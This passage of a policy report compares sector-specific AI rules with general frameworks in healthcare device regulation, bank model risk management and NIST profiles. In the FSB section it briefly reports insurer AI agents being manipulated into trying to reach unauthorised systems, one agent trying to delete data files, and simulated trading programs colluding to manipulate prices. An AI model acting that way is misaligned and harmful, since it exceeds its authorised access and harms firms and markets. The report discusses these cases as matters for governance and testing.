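Healthcare has better incident reporting than most fields. Medical device makers must report adverse events to the FDA, which publishes them in its MAUDE database, and health professionals can add their own reports. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to share AI incidents confidentially with an independent organisation. They prefer voluntary reporting because they worry that a mandatory system would stifle innovation.

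It isn't clear that either system detects AI errors well. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but if Fibresolve misses a case of IPF, the doctor may find out years later, or never, and may not connect the delay with the software. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, but makers had recalled 22 of these, about half of all the recalled devices in the study.

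Reports also don't establish how often a tool fails, because nobody knows how many scans it has analyzed. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, including how to detect drift. Until the FDA has such a method, monitoring depends heavily on hospitals that have time for it.

### What recall studies show

Recalls are the closest thing to outcome evidence for AI devices as a group. Lee and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them involving diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after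 adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty.

The US health department, FDA's parent, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" these figures. It did not offer others.

Ren and colleagues found that 43 of the 903 devices they studied had been recalled. They found fewer recalls among devices with a clinical study, but the difference shrank once they accounted for other device characteristics.

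| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device with no reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study, but their estimated risk was only about a third higher. The ranges around the estimates also overlap almost completely (1.2% to 12.7% with a study and 1.6% to 16.8% without). Including hardware was a strong predictor of recall. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices, so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

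The two studies make it plausible that clinical testing before sale prevents some recalls, but they don't establish it, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since some are precautions and a dangerous product that nobody investigates is never recalled.

The studies also don't compare sector rules with general ones, since every device in them had gone through FDA review. They are more useful for deciding how demanding a sector rule should be. If the association is causal, FDA could prevent some failures by requiring clinical tests for more 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring those tests or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies further data.

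Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device were the most common type, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. This supports IMDRF's principle of testing the software together with its users. NIST's framework also covers human oversight, but a hospital or device maker is more likely to know that a tired radiologist at the end of a night shift may simply accept the software's answer.

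### The complaint of double regulation

European medical technology companies wanted the same treatment as machine makers. After the Omnibus deal in May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE complained that these companies still face overlapping obligations. By its count, 95% of them are small firms and scale-ups. It said companies no longer launch medical devices in the EU first, and that duplication under the AI Act would make this worse.

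One assessment covers both medical device law and the AI Act, as it did for machinery before the Omnibus, so the overlap is smaller than the phrase "double regulation" suggests. MDCG explains that a manufacturer can also keep one technical file and one quality management system for both laws. Assessment bodies can still check a sample of products where device law allows it.

But the companies do have a case. Both laws deal with changes to a product, and the AI Act has its own definition of a substantial change. Companies also have to wait for guidance, because MDCG plans to explain how the AI Act's data rules apply to medical devices only after the Commission has adopted general guidelines on those rules. A small firm designing a clinical study now may have to choose its patients before it knows what the rules require, and it can't easily repeat the study.

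Sector guidance can also prevent a general duty from causing harm. The AI Act requires human oversight, and for most systems a stop button is an obvious way to provide it. A company that read only this general rule could easily design the wrong control for a surgical robot. MDCG points out that such a robot should not let a person interrupt a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

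The main argument for keeping both laws is that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. As with machinery, a safety law can address bias that makes a product less accurate for one group, but it may miss unfair treatment that injures nobody. Suppose software sorts scans by urgency and consistently puts one group later in the queue, although radiologists still read every scan in time. Device law does little for those patients, but the AI Act requires the manufacturer to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

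However, the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) and right to an explanation (Article 86) apply only to uses listed in Annex III. They don't cover an AI system that reads scans if it is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Patients would therefore lose fewer rights than it might seem if medical devices were moved to Section B of Annex I, but losing the rules on data and bias would be serious unless the Commission copied them into device law.

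### Software that is not a regulated device

Many AI tools in hospitals never go through a device regulator, including software that writes up consultations, schedules appointments or prepares insurance claims. Palmieri and colleagues say the FDA has concentrated on automated AI and has done less about tools whose output a doctor reviews. They think it would need a much larger budget to cover everything.

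In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert from the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays. The alert missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it went off in 18% of all stays. Hundreds of hospitals were using it, although the FDA had not authorised it. Hospitals could have discovered the problem by testing the alert locally, but most had no obligation to do so.

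The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers software that federal device rules leave out, along with administrative tools. But it is voluntary, and it works best in large hospitals that already have staff who can run the tests.

The EU has a different gap, which affects devices that need no outside assessment. These include most software in the lowest risk class and, under certain conditions, devices that a hospital makes for its own use. If a hospital trains its own model to read lung scans, no outside body checks it under device law, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply either. Having two laws gives patients no extra protection here, because the AI Act takes its high-risk threshold from device law. MDCG recognises that in-house AI can be risky and has promised further guidance.

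### Chatbots and health questions

Health rules apply even less to general chatbots. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. A company that sells a chatbot for general use and doesn't present it as a way to diagnose or treat disease usually needs no device authorisation, even if millions of people ask it about chest pain. The Joint Commission's guidance is for healthcare organisations, so it could cover a chatbot that a hospital provides but not one that a patient uses at home.

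General rules do apply here. In the EU, companies that develop general-purpose models have duties under the AI Act, and providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Neither rule sets a standard for medical answers. A sector regulator would know what to test, such as whether the chatbot sends somebody with heart attack symptoms to hospital, but it has no clear authority over the product.

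The same models are also used in regulated devices. IMDRF warns that makers may build devices on foundation models (large general models that other companies adapt) that they don't control. A change control plan works for Fibresolve because IMVARIA decides when to change its model. If a device maker rents a model from another company, that company can change or withdraw it at any time. The maker could insist on a fixed version in its contract, but a small firm may not have the bargaining power to get one.

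## What has finance gained from its own AI rules?

Finance has gained a routine for checking models that is older, and in places more exact, than any general AI framework. In February 2026 it also gained a list of 230 controls that adapts NIST's framework to financial firms. But in April the US banking agencies loosened their main guidance on models and left generative AI and AI agents out of it. A British survey suggests that nearly all firms have written AI policies but far fewer keep testing their systems. There is hardly any evidence on whether the rules reduce losses or discrimination.

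### How a bank checks a model

Model risk management is banks' practice of validating, monitoring and governing the models they use to make decisions. In the US it took its modern form in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance known as SR 11-7. A few years earlier, many banks' models had badly underestimated mortgage losses. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same basic steps. A bank with $80 billion in assets might, for example, follow these steps for a machine-learning model that scores applicants for personal loans.

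The bank first records the model in an inventory, with enough information for someone else to understand its risks. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That includes the credit score, but not a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income or a fixed rule that rejects anyone under 18.

Next, the bank rates the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and input data quality. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and for what purpose. A score used to decide $5 billion of lending a year is highly material, so the bank checks it most thoroughly. For a model that only predicts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for a change in use.

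Validators then examine the design, including why the developers chose this method and these data, and compare predictions with results. Suppose the model gave each of 20,000 loans a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, there is only about a 2% chance of more than 440 defaults, so 470 would suggest that the model underestimates the risk of default. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validators have to judge whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed. SR 26-2 lets the bank set the performance threshold, much as NIST lets the user set risk tolerance.

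The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because customers, products and markets change. If the model gets worse, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it or add an overlay (an adjustment on top of the model's output).

"Effective challenge" applies at every step. It means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. NIST's Measure 1.3 also calls for assessors who did not build the system, but it doesn't mention standing. Standing is probably the most useful of the three conditions, because a bank can ignore even an excellent report on a profitable model if a junior analyst wrote it.

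### What the agencies loosened in 2026

SR 26-2 is more relaxed than SR 11-7 on nearly every point where the two differ.

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | No general size limit, though one agency applied it only above $1 billion in assets | Mostly those above $30 billion |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
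| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people who neither build nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text also states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. That guidance was the only document in the set specific to credit scoring.

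Some of this may improve safety. Reviewing every trivial model each year takes time that validators could spend testing important ones. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the old guidance was a defence against bad models, while the new guidance also takes account of the risk of not using models. The $30 billion threshold is harder to justify because it is based on the bank's size rather than the model's risk. A $20 billion lender that makes nearly all its loans with one complex model is more exposed than a much larger bank that uses the same model for a small part of its business. SR 26-2 says it may be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, but it leaves smaller banks to decide whether their exposure is significant.

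A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can plan and carry out multi-step tasks on its own. The guidance still covers other AI, including the credit-scoring model. For anything it doesn't cover, the bank's own risk management has to determine the controls.

That reason is only partly convincing. Outcomes analysis does fit a chatbot badly, because there is no single correct reply to compare its answer with. But an inventory, a clear statement of purpose and a person with the standing to object are as useful for an AI agent as for a credit score, and they don't go out of date when the technology changes. A US bank now has more guidance on a decades-old statistical technique than on an agent that can move customers' money. Another American Banker article complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI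 for themselves.

The agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Financial Express later reported that regulators were questioning banks informally but had not yet told them what to do. The agencies do not appear to have issued the formal request by early December 2026.

### From 72 outcomes to 230 controls

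The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of AI terms on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed the framework with more than 100 financial institutions. Unlike SR 26-2, the framework builds directly on NIST's AI RMF, so it is a sector profile in the ordinary sense.

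The financial framework has 230 control objectives, about three for each of the 72 subcategories in NIST's framework. The objectives cover governance, data, development, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes a matrix that links each control objective to a statement of the risk it addresses and to principles of trustworthy AI. A user guide adds background and a glossary.

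A firm doesn't have to start with all 230 controls. It first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, which places it at a stage. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the matrix sorts the controls by stage, so the firm can expand its risk management as it uses more AI. This should help a small credit union, which could hardly staff 230 controls for one document-search tool.

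A firm's stage of adoption is a poor guide to the danger of a particular use. A small lender might use AI only to decide who gets a loan. If that lender scores as a beginner on the questionnaire, it starts with fewer controls than a large insurer that uses AI to summarise meetings in every department. Model risk management handles this better because the bank rates each model separately. A firm could sensibly use the questionnaire to plan its overall programme and the materiality rating to decide how strictly to control each system.

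NIST's Measure 2.5, on validity and reliability, becomes more specific in banking. SR 26-2 names two tests of how far a model's results generalise. An out-of-sample test uses borrowers whose records the developers did not use to build the model. An out-of-time test uses loans from a different period, because a model built on data from good years may fail in a recession.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, many controls in the Treasury-backed framework specify system behaviours, owners, and evidence that should withstand an audit. For the credit-scoring model, such a control might make the head of validation responsible for an out-of-time test before launch. It might also require a signed report that compares predicted with actual defaults and records what the bank did about the difference. An auditor could check all of this in an afternoon. The financial version has better tests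 and clearer responsibility than Measure 2.5, but like the farm and hospital documents it sets no pass mark, so the bank would still choose how large a difference to tolerate.

The framework creates no legal duties, but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contracts. If that happens, suppliers may find it more demanding than SR 26-2, because banks can contractually require them to follow its controls.

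### Twelve practices from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and the final version followed on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, which the draft calls a menu. Four deal with governing AI across the whole organisation. The other eight apply to particular uses of AI and cover risk assessment, choice of model, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers.

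Most of the practices are hardly specific to finance, and the list would need few other changes if "hospital" replaced "financial institution". When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said that it did not intend to set an international standard, and that it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from frontier models, though some practices would help with those risks.

The FSB, however, looks at risks that build up between firms, which NIST's framework largely leaves aside because its users are individual organisations. If ten banks each have their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, the chance that two or more will go wrong in the same year is only about 0.4%. If all ten rent one model from the same supplier, the chance that all of them will go wrong together is 1%. A bank can record its own dependence on a supplier, but it may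 not know that nine competitors have made the same choice.

Trading has a similar problem. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), describes a Wharton business school simulation in which trading programs responded to one another's moves. The programs could gradually come to manipulate prices without communicating, even though each might pass its own bank's validation.

The FSB also covers the technology that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version includes more on AI agents than the draft did. In one of its case studies, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

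Another case from the draft shows how awkward the American exclusion is. A medium-sized bank uses generative AI to extract figures from small companies' documents and draft credit proposals. The tool was more than 80% accurate at extraction, and it cut the time for a first draft from over a day to 15 minutes. In the US, SR 26-2 would cover a scoring model that used those figures but not the tool that supplied them. A careful validator would still check the figures, because SR 26-2 treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk. But it doesn't cover a misleading sentence in the proposal that leads a loan officer to ignore the score.

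### What European supervisors found

European banks will have to follow a general AI law, the AI Act, as well as banking law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) spent 2025 checking whether the Act's high-risk duties conflict with EU rules on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payments. It reported "no significant contradictions" and described the Act as complementary to the sector's laws, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EBA also saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

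One reason is that the AI Act already makes allowances for banks. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law automatically meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and can keep the Act's technical documents and logs with its existing records. The financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for AI that banks use in their financial services, so a bank shouldn't face a second inspector unfamiliar with lending. Lawmakers thus reduced duplication for banks in 2024 while keeping them under the Act, whereas they later took machinery out of it.

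The EBA's finding covers only conflicts, and some duplication remains. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the annex to the EBA's letter to the Commission lists banking duties that resemble those in the AI Act but that the Act makes no allowance for. For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common approach among supervisors, which may matter more to banks than another guideline.

According to the law firm Linklaters, the European Central Bank found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. This weakens the argument that banks have nothing to learn from a general AI law. The Act's duties on training data overlap with existing standards on paper, but if few banks apply those standards properly to AI, a binding duty could still change their behaviour.

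The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car and home insurance. In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act does not treat as high-risk. The sector guidance therefore covers systems that the Act's high-risk rules leave out, which is more useful than having two documents cover the same product.

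### One credit-scoring model under three sets of rules

Suppose the bank with $80 billion in assets also lends to consumers in the EU through a subsidiary and uses the same model there. The bank built the model itself, so it may be both "provider" and "deployer" under the AI Act and have the duties of both, as EIMF's *EU AI Act* points out. In the table, "new" means the AI Act adds something the bank did not clearly have to do before.

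| Duty | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the model and monitor it | SR 26-2, US credit law in some cases, EU banking law, AI Act | Duplicated |
| Run a quality management system and keep records | EU banking law, AI Act | Duplicated, with allowances for banks |
| Give rejected applicants an explanation | US credit law, EU credit and data protection law, AI Act | Duplicated |
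| Examine training data for bias and gaps | AI Act | Mostly new |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | AI Act | Mostly new |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | AI Act | New |
| Register the model in an EU database | AI Act | New |
| Report serious incidents, including breaches of rights | AI Act | New |
| Compare approval rates by ethnicity | US credit law restricts the data, AI Act requires checks for bias | Conflicting, if the bank wants one test |

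Most of the duplicated duties protect the bank as well as its customers, while most of the new ones are meant to protect the applicant. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and does not mention discrimination. A model could predict defaults accurately on average and earn a good profit, yet still reject reliable borrowers from one ethnic group. A validator who followed only SR 26-2 might not object. In the US, fair-lending law is meant to deal with that case.

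The main American rule is Regulation B, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. It also lets a lender use age in a credit score only if the lender developed the score by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically, and the score must not count old age against an applicant. For scores that use age, binding law therefore requires a check that SR 26-2 only recommends. This duplication is useful because the legal requirement would remain if the agencies loosened their guidance again.

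The explanation requirements overlap less than they appear to in the table. Regulation B entitles a rejected American applicant to specific reasons. In the EU, new consumer credit rules that began to apply on 20 November 2026 let applicants ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so the bank can probably satisfy both laws with one good explanation to each European applicant.

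The conflict over ethnicity is more serious. Under Regulation B in the US, the bank has to estimate an applicant's ethnicity. In Europe, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. No applicant falls under both laws, so the bank can comply with both, but it cannot run the same test in both markets.

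The American test is also weaker. Suppose the bank approves 80% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size. If guessing from surnames misclassifies 20% of each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the bank will measure approval rates of 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

The result changes again if the bank uses a similar model for loans to companies. The AI Act's high-risk category covers models that assess people's creditworthiness, so a model that scores only companies is outside it. Regulation B, the older sector law, has wider coverage on this point because it also protects business borrowers.

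### Policies, tests and results

Britain has the best recent figures on how financial firms use AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

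In the full survey, 94% of firms had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. Monitoring is a basic step in model risk management, so the gap between policy and practice is large. The firms reported on themselves, and those with good controls may have been more willing to answer, so the industry-wide figures could be lower. Finance isn't obviously ahead of healthcare here, since 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, though the two surveys asked different questions.

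Firms also depend heavily on suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. SR 26-2 doesn't apply in Britain, but it describes good practice. A bank, or someone it hires, should validate the supplier's model and understand its design, data and performance. A firm that relies on assurances is doing roughly what a small hospital does when it trusts the vendor.

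British financial firms seem content with the current rules. Banks and insurers told the Bank of England's supervisory arm at meetings in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). This is useful evidence about the burden of the current rules but weak evidence about safety, because the people who lose out from a bad credit model were not at the meetings.

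The results in the FSB draft are banks' own figures on the benefits of AI. One bank says an AI agent that proposes fraud rules for staff to approve helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier. This comparison does not separate the agent's effect from other possible causes, such as criminals moving to other banks or customers becoming more careful.

Another bank used machine learning to find small companies that might soon miss their loan payments. It says it identified over 95% of bad loans at least three months ahead, and that over 80% of the borrowers it flagged as at risk avoided default after it contacted them. The draft gives no false alarm rate, so the second figure could be very weak evidence that the bank's help worked. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 borrowers are heading for default, and the model flags 19 of them along with 10% of the other 980, or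 98. Even if the bank's help achieves nothing, 84% of the 117 flagged borrowers will avoid default, because those 98 were never in trouble.

Neither case tests the value of governance rules. To test it, a researcher would need to compare similar firms that validate their models to different standards.

An audit can't supply this evidence either. Suppose a control requires a bias test every quarter, a named owner and a signed report. A bank runs the test on 200 applicants from each of two groups, and the model's true approval rates for those groups are 60% and 52%. At the usual 5% significance level, the test has about a 37% chance of detecting the difference. The bank will usually miss the difference, the owner will sign the report, and the auditor will correctly record that the control is in place. The 230 control objectives make it much easier to find a bank that never ran the test. They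 would reduce discrimination only if the test were large enough to detect it and the bank then changed the model.

The agencies may have accidentally created a chance to measure some of this. Since April 2026, the model guidance has generally not covered US banks with slightly less than $30 billion in assets, but it still covers slightly larger ones. Researchers could compare the errors in the two groups' loss forecasts over the next few years and see whether the gap grows. Few banks are close to the threshold, and some of the smaller ones will keep their old routines, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. To learn anything about discrimination, the agencies would also need approval rates by demographic group, which Regulation B makes hard to collect.

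## Can sector profiles share a common core, and what falls between them?

Banks can trace the 230 controls in their new AI framework back to the 72 subcategories of NIST's AI RMF. If other sectors also mapped their documents to the AI RMF, a company that sells to several of them could start from one list. A common core reduces the work of comparing rules, but two regulators can still want different tests for the same item. It also leaves open who is responsible when one general-purpose model fails in several sectors at once.

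### Twenty-eight crosswalks or eight

Suppose eight sectors each publish an AI risk document with its own structure. To find where the requirements overlap, a supplier to all eight needs a crosswalk between every pair of documents, or 28 in total (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* documents). If each sector maps its document to one core framework, eight crosswalks are enough. The supplier can then compare the machinery document with the banking document, for example, through their mappings to the core.

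A shared core saves more crosswalks as the number of documents grows. With only three documents, there are three crosswalks with or without a core. Adding a ninth sector would take eight new crosswalks without a core and one with it.

A core also makes matches less reliable, because most comparisons now go through two crosswalks. If 90% of the matches in each are right and the errors are independent, about 81% of the combined matches will be right. A change to the core can also affect all eight documents. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and if it removes or renumbers subcategories, everyone who has mapped a document to version 1.0 will have to recheck the mapping.

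The number of crosswalks may soon matter less, because an AI model can probably draft 28 almost as easily as eight. Vance reports in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (2026) that NIST has drafted a guide to using AI to analyse its cybersecurity framework and prepare profiles. People who know both fields still have to check the matches in each crosswalk.

### Matching items, different evidence

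A company might sell the same person-detecting camera to tractor makers and to hospitals, which use it to warn nurses that a patient has fallen. A crosswalk would correctly match the two sectors' items on validity. But the hospital could learn almost nothing about how well the camera detects patients under blankets on a dark ward from 30,000 successful trials with dummies in a field. The crosswalk saves the company the time it would have spent finding the right item, which is probably a small part of the work, and the company still has to run the second set of tests.

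A 2024 NIST guide to mapping documents deals with part of this problem. In one of its methods, whoever writes the crosswalk labels each match to show whether the two items are equal, one contains the other, or they only overlap. This is much better than a bare table, but the labels compare what the items mean, and two items can mean the same thing even if one regulator accepts 100 trials and another wants 30,000.

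Mapping works better when one side consists of technical specifications. O-RAN is a way of building mobile networks from different makers' parts, and an industry alliance writes its security specifications. NIST's draft *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes how parts that conform to those specifications support particular outcomes in the cybersecurity framework. An agency can therefore check a part against an exact specification and know which general outcomes it supports. AI has few specifications that exact. The farm standards, for instance, have no required detection rate to map.

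### Twelve years of cybersecurity profiles

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is the best precedent for a common core with profiles. NIST first published it in 2014, and version 2.0, released in 2024, has six functions and 106 subcategories. Like the AI RMF, it is voluntary for private companies. Each Community Profile applies the CSF to one setting and sets priorities among the framework's outcomes.

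Nobody knows very well how many organisations use the framework. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and transport, and assigns each a lead agency. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 sectors, eight years after the framework was published. In nine sectors, they had taken no steps to find out. These figures cover the framework as a whole, and no comparable count exists for individual profiles. Because most agencies didn't know whether companies in their sector used the core, they also couldn't tell whether it had prevented any attacks.

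There is better evidence that regulators accept it. In August 2025, the council through which US bank regulators coordinate retired its cybersecurity questionnaire and referred banks to several replacements. These included the CSF and an industry profile of it from the Cyber Risk Institute, which later developed the financial AI framework. The council did not endorse any of them, so a bank can complete the profile and still get a bad examination result. Ohio went further in 2018 and gave companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as the CSF.

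Profiles that share a core can still interfere with each other. NIST's manufacturing profile already applied to chip factories when NIST published the first draft of a semiconductor profile in February 2025. On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a second draft that, in response to comments, refined the relationship between the two profiles, removed tables on criticality, and clarified that the new profile is voluntary and non-regulatory. The comment period runs until 4 March 2027, so the semiconductor profile will have taken more than two years, even though it covers one industry and NIST has been writing cybersecurity profiles for about a decade.

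Nesting profiles this way makes sense in principle, because the manufacturing profile can cover what all factories share and the semiconductor profile only has to add what is different about chips. But if both set priorities for the same outcome, a chip maker has to know which applies, and NIST's profiles, unlike machinery standards, have no rule of precedence. Removing the criticality tables may have made conflicts less likely, but it may also leave chip makers with less advice on what to do first.

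NIST has also tried covering several sectors in one document. Its draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) deals with computers that control physical equipment. NIST restructured the guide around the CSF and expanded its introduction to cover water systems, food and agriculture, freight rail and ships. A single guide avoids unclear boundaries between profiles, but it has less room for the details of each sector.

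### The critical infrastructure profile

The planned AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure would also cover many sectors at once. According to the concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 7 April 2026), its main aims are to guide operators towards specific ways of managing AI risk and to help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

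NIST's second aim, to harmonise and bridge definitions of terms across AI, infrastructure and related fields, may be the more useful one. A water engineer who wants software to "degrade gracefully" probably means that the pumps keep running at a safe rate when a sensor fails. A vendor used to office software might think an error message is enough. NIST is also asking operators where existing guidance is confusing or contradictory, which could at least produce a list of real conflicts.

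The federal government's switch to the term "super intelligence" has also created a terminology problem, because the existing legal definitions have not changed, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.

The concept note lists eight example systems, and some are more concrete than anything in the AI RMF. One is a plant monitoring system that operators harden against hostile inputs and watch for conditions in which they have not verified it. Another is a robot or vehicle with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and a fail-safe controller that always responds to the same fault in the same way.

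Sector profiles can also share a definition of "fail-safe", such that the system moves to the state in which it is least likely to cause harm. Each profile must still specify what that state is and how quickly the system must reach it. A driverless tractor normally fails safe by stopping, but if the only pump supplying a hospital stops, that is itself the dangerous failure.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest a similar division for human oversight. The common core is a set of four oversight modes that every sector could use, and the sector-specific part is the choice of mode, which depends on the task's complexity, the level of risk, and the severity of possible consequences. They also warn that AI designed for ordinary statistical uncertainty copes badly with cascading failures, when one breakdown causes others. This supports tighter limits in a crisis,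 which a profile based on normal operation could easily leave out. The paper proposes the scheme but does not test it.

NIST has not published a draft of the profile. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still listed only the concept note. The agency has set up a community of interest that anyone can join, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) encourages standards experts to suggest documents the profile should align with. If the profile takes as long as the semiconductor profile, operators will not have a final version until 2028 or later.

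### Profiles for a technology

Some profiles cover a technology without specifying a sector. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a December 2025 NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, goes through the CSF's outcomes and adds what AI changes about each. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

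Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of the additions, such as issuing each AI system its own identity and credentials, keeping tested backups of critical AI assets, and defining conditions for switching off an AI system's autonomy during an incident. A bank and a water company can both use these items almost unchanged, because a stolen password works in much the same way in both. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026. It was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which is now the project's name.

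The University of California, Berkeley has a profile for companies that develop general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It follows the structure of the AI RMF, but NIST lets organisations choose among its subcategories, whereas the Berkeley profile sets a minimum of high-priority steps. Under the profile, developers should set risk thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, have people try to make their models misbehave, and review all the high-priority steps before each major decision to develop or release a model.

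Two of these steps are particularly relevant to sector rules. One is to check whether a model could cause severe harm through "correlated failures or errors across high-stakes deployment domains", which no sector profile is well placed to do. The other is for each organisation to take on the risk management tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the chain. The developer would therefore look for weaknesses in the model, and the hospital would test the model on its patients' records. Barrett and colleagues say their profile does not provide all the guidance that particular industries may need.

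Sector and technology profiles fit together reasonably well in principle, but using them together takes a lot of reading. A US water company that wants an AI agent to help run its pumps could reasonably consult the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile, the critical infrastructure profile once it exists, the CSF, the Cyber AI Profile, the guide to operational technology, and a planned set of security controls for AI systems. These seven voluntary documents come from one agency but are built around two different cores. Infrastructure operators include one-person local water authorities, as OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* points out, and an operator that small will probably read none of these documents.

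### One model in many sectors

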